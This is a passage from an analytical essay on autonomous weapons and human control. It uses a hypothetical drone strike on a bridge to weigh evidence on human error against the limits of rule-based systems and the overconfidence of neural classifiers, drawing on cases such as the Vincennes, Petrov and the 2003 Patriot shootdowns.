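Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, argued in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that the debate about autonomous weapons pays too much attention to the moment of firing. People also control a strike when they collect intelligence, choose the target and plan the attack, and these steps can catch mistakes that the person at the trigger would miss. If he is right, a machine out of contact is not entirely unsupervised, since much of the supervision has already taken place.

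In the bridge example, the planners might know that the town's evacuation route runs over the bridge, or that a friendly battalion plans to withdraw across it at six o'clock. They would then cancel or move the strike. But if the battalion changes its plan after the drones have lost contact, the planners may learn of the change and have no way to update the drones. After a bad strike, they can keep the next wave on the ground, which offers some protection against a flaw that all the drones share, unless the commander has already launched them all.

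The protection also depends on people doing the checking. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring in use is one of the main ways the department could learn that a recogniser fails in snow. The office that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

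Human involvement may shrink further. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, and it acknowledges that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A human who only monitors needs a working link to the system, so if this shift happens, jamming will remove more of the protection that Lewis had in mind.

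### How much discretion is left

If the order names one bridge and a twenty-minute window and requires a sighting of tanks, the commander has made nearly all the decisions. The drones can still choose their route, their aim point and which of them attacks first. Because these are choices of method, this may just about count as mission command. It leaves out disciplined initiative, though, because the drones have no authority to depart from the plan, even to achieve its purpose.

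Hepworth and colleagues believe that a robot that can do only a few things in very constrained contexts may be useful to the troops but offers little to a commander, because it can't interpret her intent or plan a mission around it. So they want machines to have more autonomy. But a machine with more autonomy will meet more untested situations, and the critics' objection is strongest in those situations.

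One compromise would be to let machines depart from the plan only to exercise restraint. The drones could hold fire, wait or return to base without new orders, but could never pick a new target or loosen a limit. That would spare the refugees whenever the drones recognised them, even if the drones could not assess the wider battle.

It is still much less than armies expect of people. Machines under this rule could not have attacked the enemy positions that the scattered paratroopers hit in Sicily. Restraint can also lead to deaths. If falling snow hides the column and the drones turn back, the tanks will cross the bridge and reach the troops on the near bank.

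## How reliably people notice that a plan no longer fits

The critics' argument and American doctrine both assume that a lieutenant would usually notice that something was wrong at the bridge. Most of the evidence on how often people manage this comes from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. It applies only indirectly to lieutenants, but much of it suggests that people often miss such problems.

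### Carrying on with the plan

Plan continuation error means carrying on with the original plan after the cues have changed. A typical case is an airline crew that lands in a storm when it should climb away and try again. A NASA presentation describes the cause as an unconscious bias, so the pilots may never have weighed the risk and accepted it.

The main figures come from *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) by the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents. The review covers 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had cited the crew. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, report that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. In those cases, they found, crews had often continued with the original plan although conditions suggested that another course would be more prudent.

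They divide a decision into assessing the situation and choosing what to do about it, much as the bridge order did. They think the greatest gains would come from better assessment, and they offer four possible reasons why crews press on:

- The cues are often ambiguous. Weather tends to get worse gradually, and a crew that diverts has to justify the cost, so it wants strong evidence before it changes course.
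- Crews underestimate a risk that they have taken before without harm. One study of mid-air collisions concluded that experienced pilots had stopped scanning the sky because nothing had ever happened.
- Safety competes with arriving on time, saving fuel and looking good to other pilots.
- Under stress, people don't think through the consequences and fall back on their most familiar response.

All four could affect the lieutenant. An empty road might mean that the column has crossed or only that it is late. If she turns back, she will have to explain to her commander why the bridge is still standing. If the column has already crossed, her main clue is its absence. Refugees in daylight are a much clearer cue, so with them she would probably be more likely to notice that the plan no longer fits.

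Even skilled people seem to miss signs that a plan no longer fits. The Flight Safety Foundation published a study of 19 airline accidents in which plan continuation bias was among the most common themes. The researchers believe that other skilled crews who knew only what the accident crews knew would be vulnerable to similar errors. NASA found that crews were overloaded in some accidents, but in many others the pilots had enough time for all their tasks and still became absorbed in one and forgot to return to another.

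Doctors have a related problem called fixation. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *On Reducing Fixation Errors* describes it as clinging to a conclusion despite contrary information, and as hard for both trainees and experienced staff to correct. For example, an anaesthetist might decide that a low oxygen reading comes from a faulty sensor and keep changing sensors while the patient gets worse.

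Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* examines how doctors handle crises in the operating room. Some fixated on one diagnosis. Others jumped from one diagnosis to the next without treating or testing any of them thoroughly, which Rudolph calls "diagnostic vagabonding". So a person can also fail by doubting too readily, and a lieutenant who changed her mind with every new report would be little use at the bridge. Rudolph traced the failures to limits in reflection, communication and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, rather than to weak technical knowledge. This suggests that more tactical training wouldn't be enough to make the lieutenant notice that her plan no longer fits.

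### Looking without seeing

People who are busy with one task can also fail to see an unexpected object directly in front of them that would otherwise be obvious. This is called inattentional blindness.

Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each set had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last set, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

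The study tested only 24 radiologists, so if they were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Experience seems to have helped a little, since none of the novices in the study saw the gorilla. Skilled basketball players are also better than novices at spotting a gorilla in a video of a basketball game. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports both results, but argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

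The gorilla had nothing to do with the patient's health, so the radiologists lost nothing by ignoring it. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on inattentional blindness, and some of the unexpected objects in them were medically important, such as a large breast mass.

Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs of roads for a second and a half and asked whether each was safe to drive on. One photograph contained a person whom the viewers had no reason to expect. Although the viewers were looking for hazards, 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

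There is therefore no single rate at which humans notice surprises. A lieutenant searching the far bank for tanks would probably see a crowd pour onto the bridge, but might well miss a few families sheltering under one end of it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying some 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), used radar data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system to compare what the system showed with what the crew believed.

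The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. An operator on the ship then picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance while the airliner flew on.

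From then on, key crew members were convinced they were tracking an F-14. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away or a little closer, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and the officer in charge of air defence passed this to the captain. According to Aegis, it was climbing the whole time. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Several of the crew later remembered a height of about 7,800 feet, but the plane fell to that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit.

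Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The air defence officer could have seen the true height on the console in front of him, but he didn't check it.

Some people doubted that the aircraft was hostile. One man in the control room jumped up and told the captain that it was "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew took the aircraft for an Iranian pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. That judgment was easier to make on Sides because the aircraft wasn't heading straight for it.

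The case counts against the critics, because here the machine had the right data (unlike in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003) and people misread it. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But the case doesn't clearly favour machines, because an automatic system with the same data and a rule to defend the ship might have fired as well. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false reports of a descent had been decisive. The aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was flying towards the ship and had not answered any warning. Aegis also could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

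### The helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had no trouble noticing the helicopters. But they mistook them for Iraqi ones, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), the congressional auditors' testimony on the Air Force investigation.

Other people were in a position to correct the pilots. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* describes the F-15s as operating under the control of an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers. The controllers did not warn the pilots that the helicopters were American, according to a New York Times report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*.

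GAO told Congress that the Air Force board blamed a chain of events that began when the task force's headquarters failed to give its component forces clear guidance. The incident resembles the case of friendly troops at the bridge. A better look might have shown the pilots that the helicopters were American, but looking harder would not have told the lieutenant whether the battalion still needed to cross. She would depend on people elsewhere to tell her, and in 1994 such people didn't speak up.

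### Five missiles

The best-known example of a person noticing in time is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was in charge of a missile-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that he sat and stared at the screen for a few seconds. He then reported a false alarm.

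His main reason was that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. According to Physics Today, he later explained that the United States would have launched a barrage if it had wanted to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that sunlight reflected off cloud tops had caused the false alarm, and that a computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections.

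Critics say machines lack this kind of judgement. Without knowing about the sunlight, Petrov asked what an attacker would be trying to achieve and saw that the warning didn't fit that aim. The lieutenant could do the same at the bridge by asking why the enemy would leave the road empty on the night of an offensive.

How close the world came to war is disputed, and we have Petrov's reasons mainly from his own later accounts. Like the crew of the Vincennes, he had firm expectations and trusted them over what his systems showed. A commander who wants subordinates to trust their judgement over their instruments will sometimes get a correct decision like Petrov's and sometimes a mistake like the Vincennes crew's, and she can't easily tell in advance which to expect.

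Petrov had some advantages. He was not in a gunfight, and he could check his first source against a second. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

### How experts notice

The psychologist Gary Klein has long studied people who make good decisions under pressure. On his account, which Orasanu and Martin summarise, experts seldom compare a list of options. They recognise what kind of situation they are in, recall something that might work, imagine how it would play out, and do it if it seems good enough. They rely on patterns learned from experience, as chess masters do when they memorise a very large number of board positions.

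The same experience can help people notice trouble. Someone who recognises a situation expects certain things to happen next, and when they don't, she has a reason to look again. This matters for the critics' argument because she can notice a new condition without having met it before, if she knows the ordinary one well enough to see the difference, as Petrov did.

The account has two limits when applied to war. The first is that Klein's experts have had long practice, while a lieutenant may be in her first battle. When Klein analysed decision errors in several fields, he traced them to lack of experience, lack of information, and failure to imagine properly how a choice would turn out. A young officer who has lost her radio is short of at least experience and information.

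Experience can also mislead people. Orasanu and Martin cite an argument that people who have had only good outcomes have no baseline for telling when things are getting worse. After ten bridges without trouble, a lieutenant may be less likely to question the eleventh.

Training may help. Orasanu and Martin suggest prompting crews to consider other options and what is wrong with the one they prefer, and note that Klein put similar advice into a training model for military decisions. But they warn that such aids won't catch every error, and that people may change their behaviour in response to them, so that errors appear elsewhere.

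### What the accident records leave out

The NTSB chose accidents in which it had already cited the crew, so its figure of 25 accidents out of 37 doesn't measure how often pilots fail to notice that a plan no longer fits. The sample leaves out crews who saw a storm, turned away and landed somewhere else, because those flights don't lead to accident investigations.

Accident records alone don't show how often crews make the right choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 crews meet weather in which they should turn back. If 950 turn back and five of the other 50 crash, the records contain five crews that carried on. The records would be the same if only 300 turned back and five of the other 700 crashed.

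Critics of machines could fairly say that the files omit a great many quiet corrections, since the NTSB itself calls American airline travel extremely safe. But the files also omit the 45 crews in the first version, and the 695 in the second, who should have turned back but landed safely anyway. A safe landing alone doesn't show that the crew noticed a problem. Orasanu and Martin, whose cases all ended badly, consider it an open question whether anyone can identify the same errors in flights that ended well. They propose looking for them in reports of lesser incidents, though these depend on someone choosing to report.

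Famous military cases are no more representative. Historians write about Petrov because the stakes were high, and about the Vincennes because so many people died. A lieutenant who held her fire because a truck looked wrong would probably not appear in any study. Neither would one who wrongly doubted a sound order and let the enemy through, unless it led to a disaster.

The second kind of mistake matters too, because a subordinate who notices every plan that has gone wrong but also abandons many good ones is little help to her commander. The captain of the Vincennes was thinking of USS Stark, an American warship that Iraq had attacked by mistake the year before. If the contact had been an F-14 and he had held his fire, investigators might have asked why he ignored the warnings.

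Experiments avoid part of the problem, because researchers can give everyone the same surprise and include everyone in the results. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) put 30 anaesthetists through simulated emergencies because real ones are rare and hard to study afterwards. But the results depend on which surprise the researchers choose. The gorilla study and the road study found miss rates of 83% and 10%, and a researcher could probably get almost any figure in between by choosing another object. Participants also usually work alone, with no colleague to ask.

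The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the critics' word "usually". But it does show that a competent person can fail to notice that a plan no longer fits, even when the information is in front of her.

### After the first mistake

People can recover after misreading a situation. *Aviation accidents and the theory of the situation* treats each member of a flight crew as having a theory of what is happening. A safe flight then depends on the crew's skill and willingness to look for errors in those theories. A lieutenant who has mistaken buses for tanks may stop firing when she sees people climb out of the first one, although nobody has given her a rule about buses.

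People can be very slow to doubt their understanding of a situation. More than nine hours after Flight 655 went down, the report from the Vincennes still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. By then the task force's headquarters knew that the airliner was overdue in Dubai.

Colleagues sometimes raise doubts that a person would not have alone. But on the Vincennes, the man who called out "possible COMAIR" got only a raised hand in reply, and the air defence officer passed on the false reports because they came from people he knew to be reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Armies want this sort of trust and list it among the principles of mission command, but here it allowed one man's error to reach the captain.

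Adding more people helps most when they make different mistakes. Four of the 24 radiologists, or one in six, saw the gorilla. If four such radiologists read the scans separately, the chance that at least one would see it is about 52%, and with twelve it is about 89%. A hundred copies of one program would do little better than one copy, because they tend to miss the same things.

Real crews fall between the two. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. The crew of the Sides, on a different ship and with less at stake, reached a different view. At the bridge, the lieutenant might be sure that the headlights belong to tanks while her sergeant thinks they look like buses. His doubt can help the refugees only if he voices it before she fires and she takes it seriously.

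## Why rule-based systems miss that a rule has stopped applying

The sergeant can doubt that the headlights belong to tanks even though nobody gave him a rule about buses. A drone under rule-based autonomy reacts to a surprise only if one of its rules covers it, so the engineers have to write rules for surprises as well. Computer scientists learned how hard this is in the 1960s, while working on problems much simpler than a battle.

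### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe a changing world in formal logic, so that a machine could work out the consequences of its actions. They could easily state what an action changes, but had trouble stating everything it leaves unchanged. This difficulty became known as the frame problem.

*The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the frame problem with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a robot takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and moves it to the garden. Anyone would say there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

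The obvious fix is to add statements that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. A system can need almost one such statement for every pair of an action and a fact. With 50 actions and 200 facts, there are 10,000 pairs. If each action changes two facts, the system still needs 9,900 statements, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to think of. Each additional action can require up to 200 more statements.

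A drone that reasoned this way would need a statement that flying north doesn't move the bridge, and another that switching on its camera doesn't move the river. A simpler drone, with only a stored picture of the bridge and a rule to bomb whatever matches it, doesn't reason about consequences. It therefore avoids the frame problem, but it also can't work out that the strike has become pointless.

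### No list of exceptions is complete

McCarthy and Hayes also saw that rules about what an action does change are never quite right. In their example, if you look up someone's number and dial it while they are at home, you will end up talking to them, unless the page is missing from the phone book, someone has inked out the number, or the phone system is down. The qualification problem is that you can add an exception for each of these, but you can always think of another.

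Suppose an engineer gives the drones the rule "if tanks are approaching on the far side, destroy the bridge". Refugees might be crossing, so she adds "unless there are people on foot on the bridge". Then she realises that refugees may come in buses, and that enemy engineers on foot shouldn't stop the strike, so the exception needs an exception of its own. She may still not have thought of a ceasefire agreed an hour ago, or of a river frozen hard enough for the tanks to cross on the ice.

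Exceptions also interact. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Whoever writes the rules can treat many combinations alike, but only if they are right that the differences don't matter.

Even if the drones hold fire by default until they see tanks approaching, the problem remains, because permission to fire has exceptions too. If friendly crews approach in captured tanks, they meet the condition, and the drones will destroy the bridge in front of them.

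### Conclusions held until contradicted

People manage without complete lists of exceptions because they assume things are normal until something suggests otherwise. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. A program that has derived that a phone call will go through can't withdraw that conclusion when it receives the fact that the line is dead.

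Researchers therefore developed logics for default reasoning, in which a program holds a conclusion until something contradicts it. A single default, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, can replace most of the 10,000 statements, so the engineers have to list only the changes.

It took years to make default logic handle change correctly. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described what became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person, who should die. But a simple default logic also allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Each story departs from the default once, so the logic provides no basis for preferring the right one. Later logics solved this problem and handled harder cases, such as simultaneous actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,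 Shanahan calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

The solution helps much less at the bridge, because the same default can make the drones keep following an obsolete order. When they take off, their database contains the statement that the column is on the far side. Nothing contradicts the statement during the flight, so it stays in the database. When they arrive, the camera shows an empty road, but this contradicts the statement only if some rule links an empty road to the column having left.

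The default also depends on most things staying as they were. This is reasonable for a robot that paints furniture, but less reasonable in a war, where a bomb can change nearly everything around it and an enemy is changing other things at the same time.

### How a system would know what matters

Philosophers saw the frame problem as broader than a problem in logic. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acted. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action.

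Shanahan uses the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, but not of the room's temperature or the teapot's colour. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could check every stored fact, but that would take far too long if it had as many as a person does. Most programs of this type therefore update only the facts directly involved, so they may miss that the spoon has moved.

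The robot can't just be told to check only what is relevant, because what is relevant depends on the task. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Engineers could write rules for recognising each context, but Hubert Dreyfus objected that these rules would never end, because a system can recognise a context only by picking out its relevant features, and it needs a still broader context to do that.

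Fodor added that we can't limit in advance what might turn out to matter. Fast search doesn't remove this difficulty. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to see that the two are worth looking up together.

At the bridge, the relevant fact might be churned-up ground on the near bank. A drone could have a clear photograph of that ground and never use it, because its rules cover only the bridge and the far side.

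People also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, as novice chess players know, so perhaps a machine needs only to foresee them about as well as we do. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where the machine should stop looking for consequences. Others doubt that the philosophers were discussing the original problem. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls their objections to computational theories of mind "merely superficially related" to it.

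Rule-based weapons may still be useful despite the wider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' objections don't apply to engineers who want useful programs rather than human-level intelligence. Critics of this type of AI reply that its successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where its designers knew in advance which facts could matter. A commander can try to create such a domain by keeping a drone's task narrow. This limits the drone's own behaviour, but the enemy can still introduce facts that the engineers left out.

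### Writing common sense down

One approach to the problem is to write down what everybody knows. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began trying to do this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports that his team had spent a person-century on the project and had written about a million statements by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts. For example, the team recorded that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

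Lenat knew that such statements have exceptions. Cyc treats most of them as true by default and places each in one or more contexts with their own assumptions. In an ordinary context, for example, you can see people's noses but not their hearts. During heart surgery you can see a heart, and in total darkness you can't see anything. Where statements conflict, Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. These methods handle many exceptions, but only if Cyc selects the right context, which Dreyfus expected to be difficult.

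Lenat hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough hand-written knowledge to start acquiring more by reading text and through machine learning. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project eventually took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, and concludes that the breakthrough never came.

Cyc did have some success. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart had placed two people next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc applied a general rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Nobody had to write a rule about those two people. A drone with similar knowledge might combine a report of torn-up ground on the near bank with the fact that tanks tear up soft ground,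 and infer that tanks had crossed. This would count against the claim that rules work only in cases their writers foresaw. But the drone's camera software would have to report the torn-up ground, and someone would need to have written the fact about tanks.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, consider it still unsettled how far applications can get without everyday common sense of the sort Lenat wanted to write down. Many of the tasks he had in mind, such as translation, have since advanced a great deal, largely through neural networks and other methods. But robot planners still need knowledge about the world, and engineers build it separately for each project. Cyc's owners also restricted access to it, which made it harder for outsiders to build on. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write down enough common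 sense for a battlefield, though it doesn't prove that nobody could. (Language models now offer a source of common sense that nobody has to write by hand.)

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its classified investigation. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a longer account. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

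The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, according to the British defence ministry's summary, which The Register (2004) quotes. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and they fired.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's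 seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

The classification and firing rules played a part in both cases. Hawley learned from a contractor's engineer that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, it made sense to let the computer run the battle and accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies found its rules for engaging targets too brittle for use against aircraft.

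A change in setting can make a rule unsuitable even if the rule stays equally accurate. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, with an invented error rate, that the system detects every missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would be under half a percent of the total. Firing automatically at every alarm might be defensible with 900 missiles but reckless with nine. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

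Crew training was a separate problem. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, and Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War it cut their training and put less experienced people in the crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to track everything in the air. Training also relied on rote drills, which Hawley thinks left the crews brittle like the software. They could follow the procedure but had little practice at recognising when it no longer applied.

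The crews also lacked information. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio query. The version in use, Mode IV, "performed very poorly", as the Defense Science Board put it, and had done so in many exercises before the war. Data links between Patriot and other air defence systems were poor too, so a battery could be almost alone. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, U.S. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, which answers the query, and found that the crew had followed procedure.

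The board often found too little data to establish exactly what had failed, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. A reply from the Tornado would probably have saved it, but the F/A-18 could have been shot down even with a perfect transponder, because the system was reacting to a missile that didn't exist. In both cases, a crew that had time to question the classification, and was in the habit of doing so, might have stopped the launch.

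The shootdowns therefore partly support the critics, because the software applied rules from one kind of war in a different kind and gave no warning that the setting had changed. But they also weaken the critics' case, because the people present didn't notice in time either. Switching the automation off wouldn't have been enough, since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement, and Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine it engaged.

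### What inspection can and can't do

Defenders of rule-based autonomy point out that engineers can read the rules. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that a system built on explicit knowledge can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge, so people can audit it. Chaudhri and colleagues also recommend curated rules for work such as income tax calculations, where the rules are available and accuracy matters a great deal.

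Being able to inspect and correct the rules is a good answer to part of the objection. Before launch, an engineer can check that no rule lets the drones release a bomb more than 500 metres from the bridge. After a bad strike, investigators can find the rule that permitted it and correct it in every copy. A commander can also see that none of the rules for the bridge order mentions whether the column has crossed, if she thinks to check.

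People who inspect a program compare it with what they think it should do. If none of them has thought of the frozen river, the rules will look fine, and a mathematical proof that the drones always obey those rules won't account for it either. Testing may reveal some of the missing cases, though it also has limits.

A rule that passes inspection can also cause a wrong strike if its input data are false. Patriot followed its rules when it shot down the F/A-18, because a false track met the condition for firing.

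The more situations the rules cover, the harder they are to inspect. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of Cyc's 30 million assertions would need about 40 working years to read them once, without checking how they interact. A commander can read a set of twenty rules in a few minutes, but it would leave out most of what a lieutenant knows.

Someone also has to act on an inspection's findings. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about the dangers of automating air defence, and argued with the Army's developers against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

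## How trained perception fails without warning

A commander can read the twenty rules of a simple drone, even if she doesn't notice that one is missing. She can't read a trained recogniser that way, because it consists of a huge number of values adjusted in training, and no single value means "tank" or "bus". It gives her a label and a confidence figure, such as "armoured carrier, 97%". She might order the drones to hold fire whenever the figure is below 90%. That order protects the refugees only if the figure falls below 90% when the recogniser is given something it can't identify reliably.

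### How scores become confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network that does this first computes a score for every class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes that have scores a and b, the confidence in the first is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. If "armoured carrier" scores 3 and "bus" scores 1, the gap is 2 and the confidence in the carrier is 88%. A gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

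The classifier's percentages measure how far one class is ahead of the others on its list, and they add up to 100 whatever the picture shows. If the camera points at a haystack and the only classes are carrier and bus, the classifier still divides 100% between them.

### Far from the training data

Confidence can also rise as an input becomes less like anything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a very common type of network. A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant.

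Suppose someone multiplies every number in an input by a larger and larger factor. There are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the scores change linearly with the factor, and the gap between the top class and the rest keeps growing. If the input is already in such a region and the constants are negligible, multiplying it by five turns scores of 3 and 1 into 15 and 5. The gap is now 10 and the confidence is over 99.99%, although the input contains no new evidence of a carrier. Hein and his co-authors showed that confidence approaches 100% in this way for almost any starting input.

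The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so the researchers also tested networks on real pictures. One network had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It was right 91% of the time on new photographs of the same ten kinds, with an average confidence of 95%. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten answers could be right, and about 83% on blurred random noise.

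One network, trained on handwritten digits, did better, with an average confidence of only 46% on noise. Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, divides its confidence almost evenly among the classes when an input is far from all those examples.

They tried to fix the problem by adding noise pictures to the training and penalising any confident answer to them. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, and its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on photographs of other everyday things it stayed at 76%. This last result is the most worrying for the bridge, because a bus looks much more like an armoured carrier than like noise.

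### Right answers for the wrong reason

One common reason a classifier prefers the wrong class is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. The network could not have learned from the training pictures that it was supposed to use shape, because position worked equally well, and so did counting white pixels,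 since the moons were smaller.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow on a beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from how common it was there.

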